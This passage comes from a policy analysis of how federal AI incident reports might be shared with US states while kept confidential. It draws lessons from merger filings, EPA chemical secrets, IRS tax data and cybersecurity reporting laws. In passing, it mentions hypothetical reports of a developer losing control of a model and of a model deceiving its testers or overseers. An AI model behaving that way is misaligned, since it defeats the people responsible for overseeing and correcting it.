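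If a company fails to file, the bill also gives it three business days after written notice to do so before the state can seek a penalty. This could defeat the purpose of the law, because a company with a secret deal could skip the filing and wait, and the attorney general can't send a notice about a merger the office doesn't know about. Bryn Williams of Colorado's Department of Law asked a Senate committee to amend the bill, which then advanced by four votes to three, according to the Colorado Senate Committee on Judiciary's *Bill Summary For HB26-1427* (2026). Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances premerger notification update despite AGO warnings* (2026), an AI-written account of the hearing, reports that Williams objected to the correction period and warned that investigations often last longer than the 120-day limit.

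Colorado expected the program to be cheap. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-126* set aside $68,052 for the first year, enough for about three-fifths of a full-time position. The state expected around 36 filings a year, or 2 percent of the 1,805 mergers that companies reported to the federal government in fiscal 2023. The first-year budget therefore comes to roughly $1,900 per filing.

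The estimate of 36 was probably too low. Colorado has slightly less than 2 percent of the country's population, so a company with sales spread evenly across the population would cross the state's threshold once its national sales in the relevant business reached about $1.5 billion. Many large mergers involve companies of that size. Brown (2026), in *State 'mini-HSR' filings place burden on attorney general offices*, described a large influx of documents that was causing friction in the offices, which also had their normal enforcement work to do.

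It is harder to tell whether any filings have leaked. The committee's record of the Colorado hearing contains no mention of a leak, but an office may not know that someone has copied a document. Only two states have been receiving copies, and for less than a year and a half, so even an absence of leaks would be weak evidence of what would happen if all fifty received them.

### What carries over to AI reports

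If Congress wants states to see federal AI reports, it should say so in the statute. The states in *Mattox* and *Lieberman* had the power to sue but were still denied the merger filings, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have left states in the same position. States also can't rely on an agency's willingness to share. If CAISI began showing them its reports informally under a vague secrecy clause, its lawyers could decide five years later that the practice had been illegal, as the FTC's commissioners did.

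The two rulings also make it less likely that Commerce could share reports under the Defense Production Act. Section 705(d) prohibits disclosure, which is a broader term than "made public." If courts would not allow confidential sharing under the narrower wording, they probably wouldn't allow it under section 705(d) without the president's national-defense finding.

Congress could use the 1980 amendment to the FTC Act as a short model. It lets the agency share information with state offices that certify they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. An AI law would have to allow wider use, so that emergency managers could also read incident reports. Congress could also add the uniform act's requirement that a state have adequate secrecy rules before it receives anything, which would help because H.R. 9925 does not address state public-records laws.

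The uniform act's division between the form and the documents would also suit AI reports. A state could receive a short notice that a developer had lost control of a model, and ask for the technical account only if it had a use for it. Giving the full set to the company's home state would work less well, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, and one state office would hold a large share of the country's most sensitive AI reports.

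States could fall back on requiring copies of merger notices because Congress had not forbidden it. New York has used the same method for AI incident reports, but section 9 of H.R. 9925 would probably block it. If it did, and a federal official failed to set up the opt-in, states would lack access to the federal filings, as they did in 1985, and could not require their own copies.

The number of filings is a smaller problem for AI than for mergers. Even if 15 companies had each answered the Commerce Department's proposed survey every quarter, they would have produced 60 reports a year, compared with 1,805 reported mergers. But attorneys general would find the AI reports harder to understand than merger notices, which their antitrust lawyers already know how to read.

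States also have more use for merger notices than for AI reports. They can challenge mergers in court under federal or state antitrust law, and Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* describes their challenges to Nexstar's purchase of Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery. A state's ability to act on an AI report depends on how much power Congress leaves it. Under H.R. 9925, a state attorney general could at least sue over a late or false report. A state that could neither sue nor regulate might still use an incident report to protect its own computers or warn the police, but it would have little use for a quarterly list of training runs.

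The Second Circuit's concern about delay hardly applies to incident reports, because the incident has already happened and no transaction is pending. It would apply to test results if Congress required federal approval before a model's release, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would. Fifty states with a chance to object could then slow a release much as they could slow a merger.

Voluntary waivers would probably work worse for AI than they have for mergers. Merging companies have a reason to share their documents with states, because they want to close quickly and need to know whether a state will sue. A developer whose model weights have been stolen gains little by telling another government, so states would be least likely to receive the most embarrassing reports.

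Frontier AI reports can also stay sensitive for longer than merger filings. Most of the damage from a leaked merger notice is financial, and much of the information loses its value once the deal closes. A description of how a company protects its model weights stays dangerous until the company replaces those protections, which may take years. Colorado's rule on destroying documents is therefore attractive for detailed security reports. It makes less sense for short incident reports, because an office that destroyed them after 120 days could not notice the same kind of failure recurring.

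## Chemical trade secrets and tax returns: sharing with states that meet conditions

Congress has sometimes let federal agencies share confidential information with states that first show they can protect it. Since 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been able to give chemical companies' trade secrets to states that sign an agreement with it, though few seem to have signed one. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends tax information to more than 250 state, territorial and local agencies and inspects their security about every three years. In both programs, a federal agency decides whether a state office is fit to receive any information, a step that H.R. 9925 lacks.

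### How chemical secrets became available to states

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to tell EPA about the chemicals they produce and import. A company can claim that details such as a chemical's exact identity, or the amount produced, are confidential business information. The original secrecy clause, printed in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of data* (2001), barred federal officials from disclosing anything that FOIA's Exemption 4 covered. It had exceptions for federal employees and contractors, and for cases where EPA found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk, but none for states. Denison (2010), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, complained that state governments, like the public, were denied access.

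States waited forty years for a change. In June 2016, Congress rewrote the clause so that confidential information "shall be disclosed" to state, local and tribal governments that qualify. Section 14(d)(4) of the act, 15 U.S.C. 2613(d)(4) in the current U.S. Code, sets three conditions:

- The government must ask in writing.
- It must want the information "for the purpose of administration or enforcement of a law."
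- It must have an agreement with EPA, which has to ensure that it has the legal authority to keep the information confidential and will protect it with procedures comparable to EPA's own.

EPA's *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2018), a guide for these governments, explains the procedure. The state sends EPA a description, usually signed by the state's chief legal officer, of its security measures and public-records law. If EPA finds them comparable to its own, the state and EPA sign an agreement. The state can then send short requests that specify the information it wants and cite the law it is administering. EPA gives the company 15 days' notice before providing paper copies or secure electronic access. A state can sign the agreement before it has anything to request, or apply for the agreement and the information at the same time.

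The company can use the 15 days to sue. For most other disclosures, a lawsuit stops EPA from releasing the information until the court rules, but that automatic pause doesn't apply to disclosures to states. A judge could presumably still order EPA to wait.

To judge whether a state's security is comparable, EPA considers whether the state trains the people who will see the documents, keeps a list of them, locks the documents up and tracks every copy. It also considers whether state law has an exemption like Exemption 4, lets a company object before a release and go to court, and punishes employees who disclose secrets. The guide lists these as factors to consider, and a state may propose alternatives.

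New York and Illinois could probably pass a similar test for AI reports, because their exemptions for business information are close to the standard in EPA's guide. California would have more to explain, because it has no single exemption for business information. Negotiating an agreement at least makes the federal agency look for weaknesses in a state's public-records law before sending anything.

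Federal law also protects the documents after a state receives them. Anyone, including a state employee, who obtains information under section 14 and willfully discloses it, knowing that it is protected, can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. The prohibition should also help state employees refuse public-records requests.

Under EPA's model agreement, a state must promptly report any lost document or change in its law. If the state can no longer protect the information, EPA immediately stops sharing while it reconsiders. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, so EPA would depend mainly on the state to report its own failures.

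### Why few states seem to have used it

EPA doesn't publish how many states have signed agreements or received data. Its web page *Requesting Access to CBI under TSCA*, updated in July 2026, gives contacts for officials but doesn't list participating states.

The number of states using this access is probably small. EPA estimated in a March notice that only six people or organizations would seek access, a figure that covers doctors and nurses as well as governments (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Palmer (2021), an official in California's toxics department, wrote five years after Congress changed the law that access had "the potential to be very valuable," which suggests that the department had not yet used it. When EPA emailed potential requesters about the paperwork in 2025, the recipients included officials from only two states, California and Washington (Barkas (2025),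 in *comment solicitation for ICR renewal*). The recipient list is weak evidence, because the rules limit such consultations to nine people.

The paperwork is a poor explanation, since EPA estimates that it takes a total of 89 hours and $6,585 a year, or about 15 hours and $1,100 for each requester. The estimate excludes locked rooms and staff training, but a state environmental agency should already have both. Palmer called the paperwork costs "minimal and trivial" compared with the expected benefits.

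EPA's slowness is a better explanation. It published its guide two years after the law changed. EDF (2018), Denison's organization, criticized the draft guide for setting no deadlines for handling requests and for not making clear that EPA must disclose information to anyone who qualifies. ECOS (2018), the association of state environmental agencies, made the same complaint about deadlines. It also objected that the draft would make states imitate EPA's security manual, prove they needed the data, and have their employees sign nondisclosure agreements, which state employees don't typically sign.

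EPA accepted several of these objections. Under the final guide, states no longer have to prove need, can make requests by email, and can provide an acknowledgment of confidentiality instead of a nondisclosure agreement. The guide still sets no deadline for EPA. Seven years later, the states were still urging EPA to simplify the process and answer requests within 30 days, in ECOS's resolution *State Access to Confidential Business Information Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2025).

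A state also has to know what to ask for, and officials who have never seen the secret part of a chemical's file may not realize that it contains anything useful. If they get the data, they may have trouble using it, because a state that restricts a chemical normally has to explain its reasons in public. In 2018, ECOS asked EPA how much a state could reveal in such cases, for example whether it could use a generic name for the chemical.

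States would find it even harder to know what to request with AI incident reports than with chemical information. People can often notice a chemical, as a product on a shelf or a smell in a river, but a state may have no sign that someone has stolen a model's weights. The opt-in in H.R. 9925 is better in this respect because an attorney general who opted in would not have to request each report.

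### Tax returns

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes federal tax returns confidential but lets certain recipients see them, including state tax departments. Most states with an income tax base it on figures from the federal return, so they can find unpaid tax by comparing what a resident reported to each government. This gives them a financial reason to accept demanding security rules.

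The head of a state tax department must request the information in writing and name the employees who will receive it. The governor can't be one of them. The employees can use the information only to administer state tax laws. Other parts of section 6103 give other agencies access, such as those that collect child support. The IRS doesn't have to notify the taxpayer before sharing a return with a state.

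Section 6103(a) prohibits state employees who receive returns from disclosing them, so federal secrecy applies to the state's copy as well as the IRS's. Willful disclosure is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years, and looking at a return without authorization is also a crime.

Section 6103(p)(4) requires each agency to keep records of its requests, store returns securely, limit access to employees who need it, report to the IRS on its safeguards, and return or destroy the information after use. An agency that does not comply can lose access.

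Some states make taxpayers attach a copy of their federal return to their state return, or repeat figures from it. Under section 6103(p)(8), the IRS can't give such a state any returns unless state law keeps those copies and figures confidential. Congress could adopt a similar rule for AI. If New York collected copies of federal incident reports from developers, it would have to keep those copies confidential by law before Commerce could send it any reports.

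The detailed security rules are in IRS Publication 1075, *Tax Information Security Guidelines For Federal, State and Local Agencies*. An agency must generally put at least two barriers, such as a locked room and a locked cabinet, between the records and anyone without permission to see them. It must also encrypt the data, keep it inside the United States, train employees every year and check the fingerprints of those with access.

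An agency must submit a security report to the IRS for approval at least 90 days before it receives any information. It must file an updated report every year. The IRS visits agencies to examine their physical security and tests their computers remotely, usually once every three years. It gives an agency three months to correct a critical weakness and up to a year for a minor one.

### What the auditors found

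The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the IRS, examined this system in TIGTA's *Efforts to Oversee State Agency Access to Federal Tax Information* (2024). It judged the IRS's oversight generally successful, mainly because the IRS had reviewed 98 percent of active state agencies within three years. The agencies themselves did less well in 2022:

- They owed 251 annual security reports. The IRS received 135 on time and 104 late, one of them by 392 days. It never received the other 12.
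- They reported 66 data incidents, 15 of them after the 24-hour deadline. Five were between 13 and 42 days late.
- Sixty-three agencies had critical weaknesses, for which they owed the IRS a plan within seven days. Forty-one met the deadline, 17 were late and two never sent a plan. For the other three, the IRS had not recorded the date.

A late report doesn't mean that tax information leaked, and 60 of the 104 late reports arrived within a month of the due date. The number of critical weaknesses, which the IRS defines as flaws with an immediate adverse effect on the confidentiality and integrity of tax information, is more worrying. The IRS completed 87 reviews of state agencies that year, so it seems to have found a critical weakness at nearly three-quarters of the agencies it examined. These agencies had been subject to federal security rules for years, and a new AI office would probably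 do no better at its first inspection.

In the most common incidents, employees sent information to the wrong taxpayer or emailed it when they shouldn't have, or someone gained access to it without permission. State agencies hold tax data on millions of people, so 66 incidents in a year is a very low rate per record. An office that received a few dozen AI reports a year would have far fewer chances to make such mistakes, but a single misdirected email could expose a description of how a company protects its model weights.

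The oversight has also developed slowly. Section 6103 took its present form in 1976, and almost thirty years later TIGTA still called for more supervision in *Increased IRS Oversight of State Agencies Is Needed* (2005). In a 2014 audit, TIGTA recommended that state employees with access undergo background checks consistent with the IRS's own, and that the IRS improve its on-site computer tests.

The IRS seems to rarely cut off an agency's access to tax information, perhaps because it rarely needs to or because it is reluctant to. Under the manual in force in 2022, the IRS could begin the process after an agency failed to file its security report for two years in a row. Three agencies had failed to do so. Two no longer received tax information, and the third had tried to file, but the IRS couldn't open the attachments. A state that lost access would collect less tax, so the threat is probably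 effective even if the IRS seldom carries it out.

The IRS has been less strict with another federal agency. FedScoop reported that the inspector general found unresolved security weaknesses at Immigration and Customs Enforcement when the IRS sent it tax data. Statutory conditions protect information only if the enforcing agency is willing to refuse a recipient with political backing. The IRS has also had trouble keeping track of recipients. It shares data with more than 1,120 organizations of all kinds and had no central database of its agreements with them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA*.

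### Comparing the two programs

| | Chemical secrets | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| How a state gets information | A request for particular information | A written request, which can cover regular transfers |
| Wait before the first disclosure | EPA's review, which has no deadline, then 15 days' notice to the company | At least 90 days after the agency submits its security report |
| Regular work for the state | About 15 hours of paperwork per requester, by EPA's estimate | A yearly security report and twice-yearly updates on repairs |
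| Federal inspections | None in the model agreement | About every three years |
| Number of recipients | Not published, probably few | More than 250 agencies |

The chemical program is cheaper for both the federal government and the states, but EPA has little way of knowing whether a state actually keeps the information locked up. The tax program costs more because the IRS has to employ inspectors and the states have to satisfy them. But the inspectors can find weaknesses, and the IRS can make agencies fix them, without waiting for a leak. Both programs are slow at first, but once a state tax department has approval, it can receive information regularly, while a state with a chemical agreement still has to wait at least 15 days for each request.

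Inspections like the tax program's seem justified for the most sensitive AI documents, such as a verifier's full assessment or answers about the security of model weights, but not for a two-paragraph notice that a developer has lost control of a model. If Congress imposed the same conditions on both kinds of document, it would either protect the sensitive ones too little or keep many states from receiving the notices.

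### What a small state office could manage

A small office could meet conditions like EPA's fairly easily. It would need a lawyer's statement about state law, a short list of trained readers, secure storage and a way to track copies. An attorney general's office already does most of this for evidence in criminal and antitrust cases.

Conditions like the IRS's would be harder to meet, but there would be much less material to protect than with tax returns. Even the survey the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have produced at most about 60 sets of answers a year. Two or three people could read those in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, which would avoid many of the weaknesses that IRS inspectors look for in large computer systems. A state program for AI reports might need about as much clerical work as Colorado's merger-notice program, plus someone who understood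 the reports and some help from security specialists.

Every state probably already has at least one agency that knows how to prepare for a federal security review, because the IRS's filing schedule includes all fifty. A new AI office could borrow that agency's procedures, and perhaps its staff. But precautions for tax returns are not designed mainly to stop foreign intelligence services, which might try hard to steal a report on how model weights are protected.

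For those reports, it would be safer for the federal agency to keep the only copy and let approved state employees read it on a federal system. EPA's guide already allows electronic access in place of paper copies. Keeping the reports on a federal system would spare a small state office most of the storage rules, and the state would have no copy to email to the wrong person. If state officials needed a copy as evidence in a particular case, the federal agency could release the relevant pages.

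Some offices would still miss deadlines. If fifty AI offices were as punctual as the agencies in TIGTA's audit, about 23 would file their yearly security report late or not at all. Cutting them all off from federal reports would defeat the purpose of sharing. An AI statute could instead suspend an office's access to detailed reports until the office corrected the problem, but let it keep receiving short incident notices.

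Congress would also have to choose carefully the purposes for which states could get reports. A state can get chemical data only to administer or enforce a law, and a state tax department can get returns only to administer tax laws. If Congress preempted state AI laws and copied the chemical statute's wording, a state might have trouble naming a law that a training-run report would help it enforce. For an incident report, it could cite its criminal code or emergency-management statute. An AI statute meant to inform state legislators would have to list that purpose expressly and allow officials to give them at least a summary.

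### Agreements and urgent incidents

Suppose a developer tells Commerce that thieves have copied a model's weights from a data center in Texas, and Texas has not yet applied for access to AI reports. Under rules like those for tax returns, Texas would wait at least three months for the report. Under rules like those for chemicals, it would wait at least 15 days, plus however long the federal agency needed to review Texas's laws and security. The thieves could move the weights elsewhere during either delay.

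Texas could avoid the delay only by signing an agreement in advance, which it might not do because frontier AI incidents are rare and the office responsible would have more pressing work. The chemical program began offering advance agreements in 2018, but three years later California's toxics department was still discussing access as a future possibility. States would be more likely to sign if the federal agency had a model agreement ready and had to answer each application within 30 days, as ECOS has asked EPA to do. Without a deadline, an official who disliked sharing could leave applications unanswered.

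The chemical law also has an emergency route that doesn't require an advance agreement. Section 14(d)(6) lets state health and environmental officials, as well as first responders such as police officers and firefighters, ask for confidential information when they reasonably suspect an emergency. A separate guide from EPA (2018) explains how to ask, and EPA's operations center takes calls after business hours. The company doesn't get 15 days' notice. It can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement, but disclosure doesn't have to wait for either.

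An AI statute could copy this route, but it would need to require the federal agency to make the first contact. Someone dealing with a chemical spill knows there is an emergency and can call EPA, while the Texas police may not know about the stolen weights. The agency could tell the police the location, the time and what to look for, and share the technical account only with officials who have an agreement.

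The 15-day notice would not suit an incident report either, but companies have a fair interest in knowing who will read what they file. The federal agency could publish a list of approved state offices and let developers object when it proposed to add one. A developer could then challenge an office with poor security before any incident occurred, and the agency would not have to hear the objection before sharing a report of an ongoing theft.

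## Infrastructure and cyber reports: federal secrecy that overrides state records laws

Congress has overridden state public-records laws as well as FOIA in three statutes on infrastructure and cyberattacks. A state official who holds a report under one of these statutes can refuse a journalist's request without having to find a state exemption. H.R. 9925 does not protect its incident reports this way. But the three statutes also limit how states can use the reports, so a state may be able to read a report but not use it against the company that wrote it.

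The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies volunteer about the security of systems such as power grids and water supplies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers technical data about attacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

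| | 2002 act | 2015 act | CIRCIA (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies send | Volunteered information about infrastructure security | Volunteered technical data on attacks and defenses | Compulsory reports of cyberattacks and ransom payments, plus voluntary ones |
| Who may receive it | Federal, state and local governments | Governments at every level, and other companies | Federal agencies, with anonymized warnings for others |
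| Disclosure laws overridden | FOIA and state and local records laws | FOIA and state and local records and open-meetings laws | FOIA and state and local records and open-meetings laws |
| What a state may do with it | Protect infrastructure and pursue crimes | Defend computers, prevent serious harm and pursue certain crimes | Regulate the company only if the state accepts the federal report |
| Expiry | None | December 11, 2026 | None |

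### Volunteered infrastructure reports

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government wanted to know where the country's infrastructure was vulnerable. Private companies owned most of it, and they feared that anything they told the government could reach competitors, plaintiffs or terrorists through FOIA. President Bush proposed exempting information about vulnerabilities from FOIA. A House committee widened the exemption to cover much more information and added some of the protections that industry had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

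To get this protection, a company sends the information to the Department of Homeland Security with a written statement that it is volunteering the material and expects confidentiality. If the department agrees that the material qualifies, the information becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), which the department can share with state and local governments.

Section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024) limits what state and local governments may do with the infrastructure information that companies submit to the federal government. They can't release it under any state or local records law, and they can't give it to anyone else without the company's written consent. They may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate and prosecute crimes. Nobody, including a private plaintiff, may use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good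 faith.

The consent rule would be awkward for AI reports. If a Texas emergency manager received a PCII report about stolen model weights and wanted to brief the state legislature, the developer could refuse consent. The criminal penalty is weaker than the one for chemical trade secrets. A federal employee who leaks PCII can go to prison for a year, but the section sets no penalty for a state employee who does the same.

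PCII also can't serve as the basis for a single filing, because submitting information this way doesn't satisfy any other federal duty to report it, and the U.S. Code defines "voluntary" to exclude anything the receiving agency has used its legal powers to demand. But that exclusion covers only demands by the agency that receives the information. A developer could perhaps file a compulsory incident report with Commerce and then volunteer a copy to Homeland Security, which could pass it to the states with PCII protection. This wouldn't require a new sharing law, but it would depend on the developer's goodwill. The report would also have to concern the security of infrastructure, which is easier to show for a break-in at a data center than for a model that deceived its testers.

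### Santa Clara County's map

In 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, asked Santa Clara County for its digital map of land parcels. The county had been selling the data, and the coalition estimated that buying it for the whole county would cost about $250,000. A trial judge ordered the county to provide the map for the cost of copying it. The county appealed, arguing that Homeland Security had validated the map as PCII. The map showed land along the water lines from the Hetch Hetchy reservoir, and the county said terrorists could use the map to find weak spots.

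The state appeals court ruled against the county in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (McAdams, 2009). The federal act forbids a state or local government to release protected information "if provided to" that government. The county had given the map to the federal government and had not received it from anyone, so the ban didn't apply to the county's own copy.

The court found the same distinction throughout the federal regulations. A state that wants PCII normally has to sign an agreement accepting that the federal protections take priority and promising to raise every available defense against a records request. Homeland Security can cut off a recipient that misuses the information. These rules make little sense for a government's own documents. If the map had been PCII in the county's hands, the county could have used it only for the act's narrow purposes,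 which do not include assessing property taxes or raising money by selling maps.

The county then relied on California's general balancing test and lost that argument too. An expert for the coalition testified that the lines on the map marked strips of land wider than the buried pipes, and that people could find those strips from other sources. The county had already supplied the map to 18 organizations, three of them outside government. It released the data later that year, as *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009) recounts.

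Robert Nakamae, a lawyer for the county, told the California Planning & Development Report that the decision created "a gaping loophole in federal laws," because anyone could get the information from whoever had submitted it. He overstated the loophole, because records laws apply to governments, and a private power company doesn't have to answer a records request. The county's reading would also have let any public agency withhold an embarrassing document by submitting it to the federal government.

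An AI developer is a private company too, so nobody could use a records law to demand its own copy. But a clause worded like the one for PCII would not protect some copies that states hold. If California's Office of Emergency Services collected an incident report under SB 53 and forwarded it to CAISI, the office's original would get no federal protection. The same is probably true of the copies that New York requires developers to send to DIGIT, because the court read the federal clause to cover what Homeland Security passes on. Whether those copies stayed confidential would depend on exemptions in state law.

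CIRCIA's wording is better on this point because it protects reports "submitted to the Agency" without restricting who holds the copy or how they got it. A city water department that reported a cyberattack could therefore argue that its own copy of the report was exempt, although its ordinary maintenance records would not be.

### Why Congress can override a state records law

The Santa Clara court didn't have to decide whether the federal act could displace California's records law, because it found that the act didn't apply. In other cases, the answer to that question depends on the anticommandeering doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not order state governments to carry out federal programs.

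In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down part of a gun-control law that required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers. Under that ruling, Congress could not order DIGIT to run an AI incident program for the federal government, or make the Texas police investigate every theft of model weights. The Court left open whether Congress may require states to hand over information, so a federal law requiring California to forward its incident reports to CAISI would invite a lawsuit.

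In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal statute that restricts how states release the names, addresses and photographs in drivers' records. States had been selling this data, and Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year from it. South Carolina objected that its employees would have to learn and apply a complicated federal law. The Court reasoned that Congress had regulated states as owners of databases, along with private companies that resold the data, and had not made South Carolina regulate its residents or help enforce federal law against them. It considered having to train employees an ordinary consequence of being subject to a law.

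In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court struck down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting. It rejected the argument that Congress can forbid states to do things even though it can't order them to act. It explained *Reno* as a case in which Congress had regulated an activity that both states and private parties engage in. A state could argue that a clause overriding public-records laws is different, because only governments are subject to those laws.

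The clause would probably survive anyway. Under *Murphy*, Congress can preempt state law by giving private parties a federal right, and a company that files a report under a secrecy clause gets a right to confidentiality. Congress could make the clause easier to defend by binding everyone who holds the report, including auditors and contractors. It could also let states decline the reports, as the opt-in in H.R. 9925 does. A state that had asked for a report on the condition that it keep it secret would have little basis for claiming that Congress had commandeered it.

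### Threat data under the 2015 act

The 2015 act covers smaller pieces of information than an incident report. These include "cyber threat indicators," such as the internet address an attack came from, and "defensive measures," such as a filter that blocks it. Companies can share them with other companies, states or the federal government, but must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. In return, the sections of the U.S. Code beginning with *Protection from liability* shield companies from lawsuits over the sharing.

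A state that receives this data may use it for cybersecurity, to prevent death or serious physical or economic harm, to protect children from serious threats, and to pursue crimes such as identity theft, espionage and trade secret theft. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* exempts the state's copy from all state and local records laws. For data that companies gave to the federal government, the U.S. Code goes further and requires officials to withhold it "without discretion."

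The act bars every level of government from using the data to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, but a state may use what it learns to develop rules on computer security. If an AI developer shared data showing how attackers entered its network, New York could require all developers to fix that kind of vulnerability, but it could not use the data to penalize that developer for lawful choices that left the network vulnerable.

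The act would already cover parts of an AI incident report, such as a description of the software that thieves used to copy a model's weights. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers. A report that a developer's own model had deceived its overseers would be harder to fit, because there may be no outside attacker.

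### When a secrecy law expires

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a series of short renewals and lapses since then. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses. The latest renewal, in a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

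Few members of Congress seem to object to the secrecy provisions themselves. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also limits how federal officials deal with social media companies. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would also have extended it, through fiscal 2035, as Roll Call reported.

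If the act lapses, its savings clause, 6 U.S.C. 1510(b), keeps its provisions in effect for information obtained before the expiry date. A state office that received an indicator in August 2025 could still refuse to release it that October.

Information that companies shared during a lapse is less securely protected, because the act was not in effect at the time. Congress can renew the act retroactively, and Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have extended the liability protections to cover the autumn 2025 lapse. But if a state released a document in the meantime, no later statute could make it secret again. A company could have sent the data to Homeland Security as PCII, since the 2002 act has no expiry date, but that act wouldn't protect data the company sent directly to a state or to another company.

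The lapses don't seem to have done much harm so far. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting. But this is one person's impression of a voluntary system, in which a nervous company can stop sharing. A developer required to file AI reports would have to keep filing after the secrecy clause expired, and every new copy sent to a state would be subject to that state's records law. Congress could let a reporting program expire as an experiment, but it should make the secrecy clause permanent.

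### CIRCIA's bargain

CIRCIA is the closest model for a law Congress might write on AI incidents, because it requires companies to report things that have gone wrong. A company will have 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack once it reasonably believes one has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* exempts these reports from FOIA and from every state, tribal and local public records law. Unlike H.R. 9925, it also cites the paragraph of FOIA that Congress has required such exemptions to cite since 2009.

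CIRCIA does less to give states access to reports. The section names only federal agencies as recipients. CISA must turn what it learns into anonymized warnings for "appropriate stakeholders," which presumably include states, but the section gives states no right to see the reports themselves. Any federal agency that receives a company's report of a cyberattack must send it to CISA within 24 hours, but the section sets no deadline for telling a state.

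The use limit bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company with information they obtained solely from its report to CISA, "unless the government entity expressly allows entities to submit reports to the Agency" to meet their regulatory reporting obligations. This unusual exception lets a state use the federal report for regulation if it accepts that report in place of one of its own.

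For example, say hackers shut down the computers of a water company in Ohio. The company reports this to CISA, which tells Ohio's utility regulator, and the regulator wants to penalize the company for weak security. What the regulator can do depends on Ohio's rules and on how it learned of the attack:

- If Ohio has no reporting rule, or insists on a separate report, the regulator can't act on information that came only from CISA.
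- If Ohio's rules expressly let companies satisfy the state's duty by filing with CISA, the regulator can act on it.
- If the regulator also learned the same facts from a newspaper or from a report the company filed with Ohio, the limit doesn't apply to those facts.

The last possibility weakens the offer considerably. A state with its own filing system can regulate from its own reports, so it loses little by refusing, and the company still has to file twice. The state would have reason to accept mainly if the federal report contained much more than its own. Since CIRCIA doesn't guarantee that the state will receive the federal report, a cautious regulator would probably keep its own system.

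Even if a state accepts the bargain, nobody may use a CIRCIA report, or a document written solely to prepare it, as evidence in any court or before any regulator. The parties can still obtain the company's ordinary records, such as its network logs. Ohio's regulator could treat the report as a lead and demand the logs, and those would probably be enough for a case about weak security. Proving that the company had lied in its report would be much harder, because the regulator couldn't show the report to a judge.

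The bargain is still untested. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, and CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report cyberattacks to CISA. Other organizations can report voluntarily and ask for PCII protection.

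Many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer companies and match other federal reporting rules more closely. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). H.R. 9925 would give Commerce only 180 days to replace the state reporting systems, which may be too little time given that CISA has taken more than four and a half years on its rule.

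### Applying the model to AI reports

California, New York and Illinois could accept an AI version of CIRCIA's bargain fairly easily. If a state office designated a federal rule under its equivalence clause, it would expressly allow developers to meet the state's duty with a federal report. The state would then gain the right to use the report's contents to regulate. If Congress also guaranteed California and Illinois a copy of each report, they would have a better reason to use their clauses than they have now.

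The bargain fits H.R. 9925 badly because section 9 would probably end state duties to report AI incidents, leaving nothing for a federal filing to satisfy. If Congress added CIRCIA's wording to the bill unchanged, a court might conclude that no state could meet the condition, and attorneys general could receive reports they were not allowed to use. Congress would have to exempt the suits the bill authorizes. It would also have to drop or narrow the ban on using reports as evidence, since a suit over a late or false incident report depends on showing the court what the developer filed and when.

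Some limit on how states use the reports is probably still worth having, because without one developers have good reason to report as little as possible. Congress could let states use a report to enforce the reporting rules and respond to the incident, but prohibit them from using it as evidence in other cases. A state could still sue over those other matters using records it subpoenaed from the developer.

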